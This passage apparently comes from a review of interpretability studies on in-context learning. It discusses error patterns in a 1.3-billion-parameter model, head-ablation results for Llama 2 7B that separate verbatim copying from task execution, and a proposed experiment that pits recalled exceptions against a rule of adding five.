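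Kim argues that strong priors make binding harder, but in one test the success rate was 83.3% when the model already ranked the right answer highly and 41.7% when it didn't. A later passage reverses the two figures.

The errors may be more informative than the main result. The model got 11 of 24 test items wrong, and eight of the wrong answers came from the wrong demonstration. None was the answer the model would have given without demonstrations. Kim calls this a recency bias, although the category includes the output of any wrong demonstration, not just the latest. A model that recognised the task but picked the wrong entry in the cache would be expected to make these mistakes. Eleven errors from a model of 1.3 billion parameters are too little evidence for a stronger conclusion.

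### How close the evidence comes

Feucht and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B come closest to a double dissociation. Removing token heads stops the model from copying random tokens but not from translating, and removing function-vector heads damages translation. Their description implies that the model can still copy random tokens after the second removal, which would complete the pattern for this model. But the copying and translation prompts contain different material, and the pattern is less clear in two of the other three models. Verbatim recall and task execution probably depend on partly separate heads, but calling them independent abilities would be too strong.

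A better test would measure both abilities on the same list. The prompt could contain twenty sums that follow the rule of adding five to the total, and a few exceptions such as "8 + 9: 50". For the query 8 + 9, recall gives 50 and the rule gives 22. For a new sum such as 21 + 6, only the rule gives the right answer, 32. Removing token heads should shift the model's answers on the exceptions towards the rule, from 50 towards 22 in this example, without affecting new sums. Removing function-vector heads should make the model worse at new sums but leave its recall of the exceptions intact.
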